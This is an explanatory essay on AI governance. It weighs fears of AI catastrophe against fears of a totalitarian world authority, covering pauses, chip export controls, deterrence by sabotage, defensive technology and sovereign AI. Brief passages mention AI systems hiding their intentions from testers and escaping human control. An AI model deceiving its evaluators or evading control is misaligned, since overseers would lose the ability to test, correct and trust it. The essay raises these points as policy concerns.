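Vitalik Buterin worries about both AI and the power to control it. In 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism" (Fortune, 2023). The essay agreed that most technologies leave people better off and that central control by governments often ends badly. In January 2025 he wrote that superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years and that "it's not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive", according to Bitcoinist. He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people.

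Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, counts runaway AI among the real threats to civilisation. He thinks a government that united the world would be worse, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*. He does not estimate either danger.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone in a 2023 debate about pausing AI thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, was one of the more hopeful participants. He found the arguments for catastrophe too abstract and expected most advanced AI systems to end up more ethical than most people. The UN panel's 2026 conclusions about AI agents count against that expectation.

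Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, hardly accepts the risk. In 2008 he wrote on his blog, Bet On It, that of the global disasters experts worry about, only nuclear war concerned him. He doubted that AI was a greater threat to his readers' lives than air travel. Caplan (2017) called the fears of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, "fanciful", and made a bet with him. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. If money otherwise earns 2% a year after inflation, Caplan comes out ahead on average as long as the chance of doom is below about 35%, so the bet alone is weak evidence of how small he thinks that chance is. He was clearer in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, where he compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades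 to have their full effect.

Caplan is not among those who accept the risk from AI, but he worked out the case against a world authority more carefully than the others did, and someone who fears AI can use his argument.

### Tyranny

Caplan made this case in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments, which try to remake people through terror and control of the economy and the media, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. The main ones did not last, and Caplan asked whether that was luck.

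Caplan argued that totalitarian systems do not collapse simply because they work badly. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when reform began. Reform came because new leaders, such as Deng Xiaoping in China and Mikhail Gorbachev in the Soviet Union, were no longer willing to accept the consequences of the old methods. Caplan thought senior officials lost faith mainly because they could see richer, happier countries abroad. A regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has, but then it learns little and falls behind. In the long run its neighbours become strong enough to remove it at small risk to themselves.

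A totalitarian world government would not face this problem. Its officials would have no better country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth-century world was, though one of those states might still liberalise.

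He then estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use them | 3% |
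| The same tests, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that these are guesses. They imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at no more than 20%, because a 25% risk in 20% of futures would account for the whole 5%. They do not show how much risk a particular institution would add. A world state formed by agreement among democracies might be safer than one formed by war, although Caplan expects any world government to start democratically and worries about what happens later.

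The historical evidence is thin, as Caplan concedes, since the fall of the Soviet bloc counts as roughly one observation. North Korea fits the argument poorly because the Kim family has passed power down twice despite having a far richer country next door, and it now has nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might remove it. An outside rival is therefore not enough to end a tyranny, but it still helps the victims because some can leave. The law professor Ilya Somin stressed this in an essay for the Cato Institute, arguing that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it.

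Others who take the danger seriously consider it less likely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a much lower estimate than Caplan's 5%. Somin, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, guessed that even if a world government already existed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below half, but he thought even a small chance should make people hesitate.

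Thiel makes a similar argument in the language of Christian prophecy. In some Christian traditions, the Antichrist is a deceiver who unites the world before the end of time. Thiel uses the word loosely, and told the Hoover Institution that Nero, and perhaps Napoleon, was a type of Antichrist. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) drew on recordings of them.

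Thiel's account of how such a ruler would win power does not depend on the theology. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* recounts Thiel telling the *New York Times* that one-world governance is people's "default political solution" to existential risks. On this account, a leader who talks constantly about Armageddon can therefore ask for worldwide power and get it. According to Arc, Thiel adds that people frightened of a world war will accept peace on any terms without thinking hard about them. This is a reasonable warning about treaties that governments write in a panic, and also a reason to negotiate treaties before a disaster.

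The magazine *Reason* reported that he sees the United States as the natural candidate both to hold off a one-world state and to become one. If he is right, keeping the UN weak would not remove the danger, because one country with a long lead in AI might end up ruling the rest.

Critics point to Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, noted that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his companies. As with Andreessen, that does not make the argument wrong. Lichtenberg's stronger objection is that Thiel calls AI safety researchers and climate activists "legionnaires" of the Antichrist, though unwitting ones, and a person with that belief would find it hard to consider whether a particular rule is well designed.

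### Intrusion

Inspectors could probably detect the training of a frontier model because it takes a lot of chips and electricity. Barnett argued in 2023 that inspectors would lose this advantage, and that a pause with no end date would eventually need something like a world government with a police force.

Barnett compared a global pause on AI to efforts to abolish tax havens. Most governments would like to get rid of tax havens, but they survive because each one profits by holding out. A country that built advanced AI while everyone else paused would gain far more, and Barnett thought it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He therefore expected some countries to break or refuse an agreement to pause, which the others might have to enforce by war.

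The cost of breaking it would also keep falling. Barnett wrote that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. He also cited an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved about every nine months. If both trends held for AI in general, the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall about tenfold every two years. In less than six years, the cost of training a $1 billion model would fall to $1 million. Barnett thought that human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 calculations, which cost roughly $1 million when he wrote.

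He estimates that an international ban on making advanced chips would not slow this for long. Even if the ban made chips eleven times as expensive, about a decade of hardware progress would bring the price back down. Better algorithms are even harder to stop, because many come from small experiments and published ideas. To prevent them, governments would have to police research, much of which would ordinarily be free speech.

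The assumed speed of progress is the weakest part of this argument. The nine-month figure is very uncertain and comes from one branch of AI, and progress would presumably slow if laboratories could no longer run large experiments. But slower progress would only delay the problem.

Such a pause could also end without a police state if governments found enforcement too intrusive and gave up, which most people would probably prefer. Barnett said that either outcome should make people less keen on an indefinite pause. But a pause that collapses after eight years has still given safety researchers eight years to work, while one that produces a world police force might do lasting harm.

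Barnett answered that a temporary pause might not stay temporary. Germany's nuclear phase-out, for example, grew out of a three-month moratorium. He doubted that companies could prove an AI system safe within decades if a pause required such proof before it could end. He put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. Like Kratsios, he expected emergency powers to have no natural end, in his case because an AI system might hide its intentions from the people testing it.

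### Incompetence

The other complaint about a world authority is that it would fail. Some of the best evidence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the most thorough case for stronger global governance. He pointed out that both superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear weapons could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. Treaties take time to argue over, draft and ratify, and by the time one reluctant government is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

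If an AI authority gave the United States and China vetoes, as the Security Council does, it could not restrain either of them. But neither would be likely to join without a veto.

A world body might also make poor decisions. Somin argued that voters already know too little about their national governments and would be worse informed about a global one. Bostrom conceded that a global institution might be especially prone to bureaucratic paralysis and might drift from the public interest. Regulatory capture is a danger at the global level too.

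A global authority could be incompetent at its main task and still oppressive. It might miss a secret military project while controlling universities and small companies, which are much easier to find. Caplan thought that totalitarian governments were bad at foreseeing disasters because their officials were afraid to pass on bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Still, the fears of incompetence and tyranny apply to different designs, since a body that any great power can veto is unlikely to rule the world.

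### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck rather than care. Making an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He argues that if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would have been destroyed.

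His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need cooperation between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

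Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, could not be deterred. If a technology let each of them destroy a city, governments would have to catch them beforehand. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 a person each year. Barnett quoted the passage as a warning of where an indefinite pause might lead.

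Some dangers come from governments rather than citizens. If a new weapon gives a great advantage to whoever strikes first, every state may feel pressure to strike, and watching citizens does not relieve that pressure. Bostrom mentions that a race to build superintelligence could work in a similar way. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

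This distinction limits the intrusion argument. If the danger comes from a race between a few large developers, a world authority would need to inspect only those developers. It would need something like the Panopticon only if AI that could cause mass death became cheap enough for almost anyone to build or run. Barnett expects the first situation to turn into the second, and his cost trends are a reason to take that seriously.

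Thiel told his audience that Bostrom and the other "legionnaires" argue for world government to stop science. Bostrom argues nearly the opposite. He treats a general end to research as a non-starter and argues that strong policing and global governance together would make it safe to continue research even if the hypothesis is true. He also does not endorse a world state. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he does not say whether the benefits of stronger control outweigh its dangers.

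According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. If destructive power stays difficult and expensive to acquire, the world does not need Bostrom's remedy.

### Where Bostrom and Caplan part

Bostrom and Caplan agree about much of what a world government could do. Bostrom makes nearly the same argument as Caplan when he calls it a possible "single point of failure" and says that if a pernicious ideology captured it, there might never be an experiment that revealed a better way. Caplan accepts that if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil.

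They differ over the size of the numbers. A world authority is worth the danger if

C > w × T

where C is how far it reduces the chance of a catastrophe, T is how far it raises the chance of a lasting tyranny, and w is how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Caplan's figures put T at about 25 percentage points for a single world state, against a world where the number of countries does not fall. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the authority must then reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than 25 points. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% would reject it even if it removed the whole danger. Caplan would go further, since he suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

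But if T is 2 points instead of 25, the same person should accept an authority that removes half of the danger. The answer depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. Bostrom does not estimate T, and he thinks a well-intentioned surveillance system might even lower T if governments build it carefully in a calm period instead of hastily during a crisis. He suggests safeguards such as requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the data. He admits that building a system for "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

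Bostrom and Caplan also disagree about whether world government could protect people from tyranny. Bostrom suggested that a democratic one might do so better than the present system, because a country that made a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could otherwise use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied that modern communications made it very unlikely that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. That reply is weaker if the breakthrough is an AI that quickly improves itself, because a lead of a few months might then be decisive.

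Caplan and Bostrom also disagree about timing. Caplan argues from history that "moderation and inaction are underrated", because few problems turned out to be as intolerable as they seemed. He says some countries did nothing special about poverty and became rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. This is good evidence about poverty but weak evidence about threats to civilisation, because people can only look back on disasters they survived. Bostrom argues that waiting for proof may be fatal, since a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond and an institution takes years to build. More generally, James Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk to people who study catastrophic risks, accepted that government carries risks but added that anarchy does too.

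### How far the arguments reach

Most current proposals fall far short of a world state. A body that collected reports of AI incidents would have no means of oppressing anyone, and it would need information from companies about their own systems, not about private citizens. It might be slow, and governments might conceal their worst incidents. But its failure would do little harm unless people relied on the reports as proof that nothing was wrong.

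Limits on the few hundred largest data centres are a harder case. An inspectorate that enforced them would still depend on national police and armies, and countries would remain independent, so Caplan's 25% would not apply. He would fear that the inspectorate might lead to a world state. He described how a global environmental agency could grow until it ran much of its members' domestic policy, and he thought the European Union showed how far countries would unite without conquest. Suppose the inspectorate raised the chance of a world state by one percentage point. By his figures, that would add about a quarter of a point to the chance of lasting tyranny. If tyranny and catastrophe are equally bad, the inspectorate would be worth having if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than that, which is a much easier test.

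Caplan's own numbers therefore support modest limits if AI is as dangerous as Buterin fears. Caplan would still object because he thinks the danger is tiny, but that is a disagreement about AI, not world government.

The intrusion argument applies to data centre limits only after some years. Participants in the 2023 debate largely agreed that a pause would cover frontier models, such as those trained with more computation than GPT-4, while smaller ones would remain legal or face lighter regulation. As costs fell, though, models below the limit would become as capable as those it was meant to stop. Governments would then have to lower the limit, which would bring more people under inspection, or let it lapse. A treaty that expired after a few years unless its members renewed it would force them to make that choice openly. Barnett argued against indefinite pauses and was uncertain about brief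 ones.

The most serious objection to data centre limits is that they would achieve little unless both the United States and China accepted them, and no world body can make either country do so. But the two governments could agree on limits without a world body.

Thiel's version is the broadest. In his lectures he included tax treaties, financial surveillance and the machinery of economic sanctions in the "Antichrist-like system", and according to Lichtenberg his 2026 essay adds worldwide treaties and coordinated pauses on AI. By that standard even a modest AI agreement would be suspect. But governments have signed thousands of treaties since 1945, and over the same period the UN has grown from 51 members to 193, largely because colonies became independent. A treaty can be a step towards a world state, but the number of treaties is a poor guide to how close the world is to having one.

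## What risk-accepting sceptics propose instead

People who fear both advanced AI and a world authority need some other way to reduce the danger. Some want democracies to build the most powerful AI first. Others want states to threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. Still others want engineers to develop protective technologies faster. Not all of these writers reject treaties, and most of their plans depend at some point on an agreement between rivals.

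### A lead held by democracies

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published a long series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected that AI able to do a researcher's job would produce vastly superhuman systems within about a year, and that these would give their owner a decisive military advantage. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he argued that if China built such systems first, the result might be a stable totalitarian regime covering the whole world.

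The plan that follows from this has four steps:

1. Democratic governments stop rivals from buying the best chips and from stealing models.
2. The rivals fall a year or two behind.
3. When AI systems begin to do most of the work of improving AI, the leading laboratories can slow down for safety research and still stay ahead.
4. The democracies end up with the strongest AI under their control, and use that position to bring other countries into a safe arrangement.

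Aschenbrenner thought that controlling superintelligence was a solvable problem but that a rushed developer could easily fail. He therefore cared a great deal about the size of the lead in step 3, since a two-year lead would leave room for caution that a two-month lead would not. He considered a safety treaty fanciful, because a country that broke it might gain a permanent advantage within months.

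Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente". It would scale up AI quickly, delay its adversaries' access to chips and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same terms. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

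The entente would end in an agreement between rivals, though one side would dictate the terms. The comparison with Atoms for Peace is also awkward for anyone who wants to avoid global institutions, because that programme led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Aschenbrenner has since founded an AI-focused investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei still wanted to deny chips to autocracies, which he thought would give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. He added that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, as The Decoder reported. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier work. By September, though, Amodei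 still wanted democracies to have a lead but was also asking AI companies to slow down and the Security Council to back a treaty on biological weapons.

### Chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has since expanded the controls, with reversals. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than China had previously been allowed to buy, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Dubach noted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 scorecard, that controls had been looser than Aschenbrenner expected.

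Washington tightened them again on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries (BIS (2026) described these as "remote computing arrangements"). The rule works as follows, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide:

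- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.
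- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

The rule also formally cancels most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported that the new rule came out days before Trump met Xi, amid disagreement inside the administration about how to regulate chip sales.

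The evidence on how far the controls slow China is mixed. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind, and late in 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the American leaders. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised officials in Washington with a strong model that had cost much less than its American rivals. But its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

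Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls, and the controls have never been tight. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Since that year, American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of an inquiry into chips diverted to China. Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad until the November rule, whose effect will take time to appear. The controls probably reduce Chinese companies' computing power, which limits both what they can train and how many AI agents they can run. But the lead so far has been a matter of months, well short of the two years Aschenbrenner wanted.

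The controls also depend on the Dutch and Japanese governments restricting sales, because companies in their countries make some of the machines that China would need to produce its own best chips. The November rule limits which customers a data centre in Malaysia may serve with American chips. The Trump administration, which says AI governance must be local, is therefore using American law to govern AI in other countries.

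### Is it possible to win?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argued that the entente would start a "suicide race" rather than an arms race that one side could win. Tegmark believes developers are closer to building human-level AI than to controlling it. If so, whoever builds it first will lose control of it, and the result will be disastrous for everyone even if the United States is in the lead.

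He proposed that governments allow AI tools that people can control and hold back general human-level AI until its developers can offer numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines do. Each country would adopt such standards for its own protection. The United States and China would then harmonise theirs and jointly press the rest of the world to follow. Smaller countries would have little say in the resulting global rules.

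The usual answer to Tegmark is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead can use one of those years for testing and still be ahead. This works only if the leader slows down, and so far the leading companies have mostly competed with each other. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are so close that none can pause for long without losing its place, however far behind China is. Amodei's appeal to companies to slow down suggests that he sees the problem. To use a national lead for safety, the United States would need a law that binds all its developers, or an agreement among them.

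Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop the race either. The model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why by comparing it with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear first strike pays only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where V is the value of winning, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage if the enemy retaliates and I is the cost of the attack. Suppose I is close to zero and D is 100. With an even chance of success, V must exceed 100. If the chance is only 10%, V must exceed 900. The worse the retaliation, the stronger the reason to wait.

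An AI race lacks this brake, because a country that stays out still suffers if a rival builds AI that escapes control. Someone certain that the rival will go ahead may therefore decide to race even if they accept everything Tegmark says about the danger. A commenter on his essay made the same point, writing that the only winning move is "agreement", not "not to play".

The model assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, because a rival could steal the winning model or protect its nuclear weapons well enough to keep a deterrent. It also matters whether the rival is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first and that the United States should avoid provoking it.

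Because Tegmark and Amodei both take loss of control seriously, much of their disagreement is about which disaster is more likely. Someone who thinks permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger will accept some risk of losing control to prevent it.

Winning could also start a war, because a rival that expects an AI-armed America to overwhelm it has a reason to attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how American leaders might reassure such a rival that they would not use their advantage to overwhelm it. Amodei's entente makes that reassurance harder because it openly aims at military superiority.

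### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed to use that fear to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a data company. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It is supposed to work like this:

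1. A state discovers that a rival is about to let AI systems design their successors without human researchers, which the three call an "intelligence recursion".
2. It concludes that the rival will either gain overwhelming power or lose control of the result. Both would threaten its survival.
3. It threatens to disrupt the project, and if necessary begins with spying and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres.
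4. Each side expects this response, so neither attempts a recursion.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. MAIM can therefore work only if states know where their rivals' large data centres are and whether those centres are running consumer chatbots or automating AI research, which look much the same from a satellite.

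Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that both false alarms and missed advances could be disastrous. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, as many of them missed DeepSeek's work. Spying can also speed up the race, because an agent who learns how far a rival has got can steal the rival's method.

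Wildeford and Delaney listed the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and found most of them missing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered them and other critics:

| What deterrence needs | Problem for AI, according to Wildeford and Delaney | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line that rivals must not cross | AI improves in small steps, with no equivalent of a missile launch | Fully automated AI research is such a line, and a somewhat vague line can still deter |
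| Visible violations | Developers might hide data centres or spread training across many | Frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily |
| A known attacker | A state could disguise its sabotage | The risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
| A response that works | Owners can rebuild data centres or move the training | Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for chips is fragile |

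The reply about visibility is fairly strong for today's frontier models, but the reply about the line has weakened since 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by January 2026 AI was already doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI models. If the remaining human share shrinks gradually, there will be no obvious day on which a rival should act. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months to years.

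The threat also has to be believable. In 2018 the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China would take a large risk by sabotaging an American laboratory. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over seemingly harmless research, though they note that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If laboratories became very secure against hackers, missile strikes would be the only option left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls dangerously unstable.

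Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, also objected that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat of sabotage or is sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push a determined state towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend heavily on protection. That is a smaller benefit than keeping everyone from building superintelligence.

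Much of MAIM's appeal to sceptics is that it needs no treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is true only of its minimal forms, and that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. They want rivals to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, let each other check what data centres are doing, and avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that they seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. They describe deterrence as a path to cooperation because states need a strong reason to accept inspections. They think states will rely on threats with or without an agreement, and expect the situation to be more dangerous without one.

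None of this helps once an AI is out of control. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that such a system need not fear punishment, and sanctions or even military force might not affect it. Researchers at RAND have looked for less aggressive options. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, want the United States to make its AI industry robust enough that rivals gain little by attacking it. MAIM, by contrast, works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

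### Defence

Vitalik Buterin's defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, also relies on resilience, but for the whole of society. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make attacks less harmful without requiring anyone to decide who is dangerous. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, early detection of new diseases, software proven free of certain bugs, and tools that help people check what they read. If an engineered virus spreads poorly and hackers find few weaknesses, a government has less reason to control who may use AI. This responds to Bostrom's worry that cheap destructive technology would force governments to watch everyone.

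Defenders do not automatically have the advantage, however. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI often favours attackers, and their best evidence comes from biology. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines only that December, after about 1.5 million recorded deaths. Testing and manufacturing took most of the time, and AI would shorten those stages less than it shortens design. Air filters are more promising because they work against unidentified viruses, but they would need to be in millions of buildings before an attack.

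Software supports Buterin's argument better, since one fix can protect every user, but getting people to install it is difficult. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack hit more than 200,000 computers. AI that finds flaws quickly will help defenders who can act quickly, such as large technology companies, more than hospitals with old equipment. So defence can probably keep pace in some fields if governments pay for the slow work of deploying it, but nobody has shown that it can against an engineered pandemic.

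A country can start on most of this alone, which sets d/acc apart from the other plans. RAND researchers argue that a country which loses the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if it withstands AI accidents better than the winner. But some defences alarm rivals. A perfect missile shield, which Rendall and colleagues list among the things superintelligence might make possible, would remove the other side's ability to retaliate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences in 1972 for that reason. Under MAIM, protecting data centres from sabotage would alarm rivals in the same way.

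Buterin himself doubts that defence will always be enough. In January 2025 he described a fallback, in case legal liability for AI harms proved too weak, that could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Every large AI machine would contain a chip that let it keep running only if it received signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all machines or none, so nobody could switch off one country and spare another. That removes one route to tyranny, but any of the three bodies could stop frontier AI everywhere by withholding its signature. This would be a much stronger global power than any the UN has today, and the United States and China would both have to agree to build the chips into their machines.

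## Sovereign AI and national champions

Most governments have no lead in AI to protect and no realistic way to sabotage the countries that lead. Without a world body, they can still try to own some of the technology. Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control its own AI computing power, data or models. It often relies on a national champion, a domestic company that the government backs to compete with foreign leaders.

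Jensen Huang, the president and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, did more than anyone to popularise the term "sovereign AI". According to Basu (2026) in *Nvidia's global power play*, he argues that every nation should build and control its own AI infrastructure, data and models instead of depending on American or Chinese technology giants. Nvidia has invested about $10 billion in Europe and is helping to build national AI industries in Saudi Arabia, South Korea, India, Malaysia and parts of Africa.

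Huang gains whenever a government buys a data centre full of Nvidia chips, whether or not the country becomes more independent. He also has Trump's support. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November 2026 after Trump urged it to (Peck, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

### The layers of dependence

Engineers call the inputs to an AI system the "stack". A typical medium-sized country could own some of it:

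| Layer | What the state can own | What it usually has to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power stations and the grid | Turbines, solar panels and often fuel |
| Chips | Perhaps one step, such as design work or packaging | The AI processors, which American companies mostly design and a Taiwanese company mostly makes |
| Data centres | Land, buildings and the finished machines | Servers, networking equipment and cloud software |
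| Models | A home-grown model, or a foreign one that local engineers have adapted | Access to the strongest models |
| Data | Public records, archives and text in its own languages | Tools for cleaning and labelling |
| Rules | All the law on its own territory | Nothing, though a supplier's home government has laws too |

*Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) lists the five elements of Nvidia's advice to governments, none of which is making chips. Nvidia advises them to treat AI as an economic and security priority, train a workforce, train models on local data, support domestic companies and create locally owned "AI factories", its name for data centres built for AI.

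A country's independence in AI depends less on how many layers of the technology it owns, such as chips or models, than on how quickly someone else could take one away. Chips that have been delivered keep working after a dispute with the supplier, though they fall behind newer ones within a few years. A country can also keep running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, once it has a copy. But a foreign company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access within hours.

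### Four approaches

France's Mistral is the best-known national champion outside the United States and China. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and it trains its own models and releases many of them with open weights. Its investors include Nvidia and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, so it is a European champion as much as a French one. Germany's nearest equivalent, Aleph Alpha, has merged with the Canadian company Cohere. Public projects have moved more slowly. Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, pointed out that the EU had scaled down its plans for very large AI data centres and repeatedly delayed a law meant to speed up construction.

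In 2024, India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, which gives startups and researchers subsidised access to chips and supports companies that train models in Indian languages. But American companies are paying for much of the infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that Google plans to invest $15 billion in India over five years and Microsoft $17.5 billion over four, and that Amazon has committed $35 billion. Indian law will apply to the data centres that Google and Microsoft build, but the two companies will own them.

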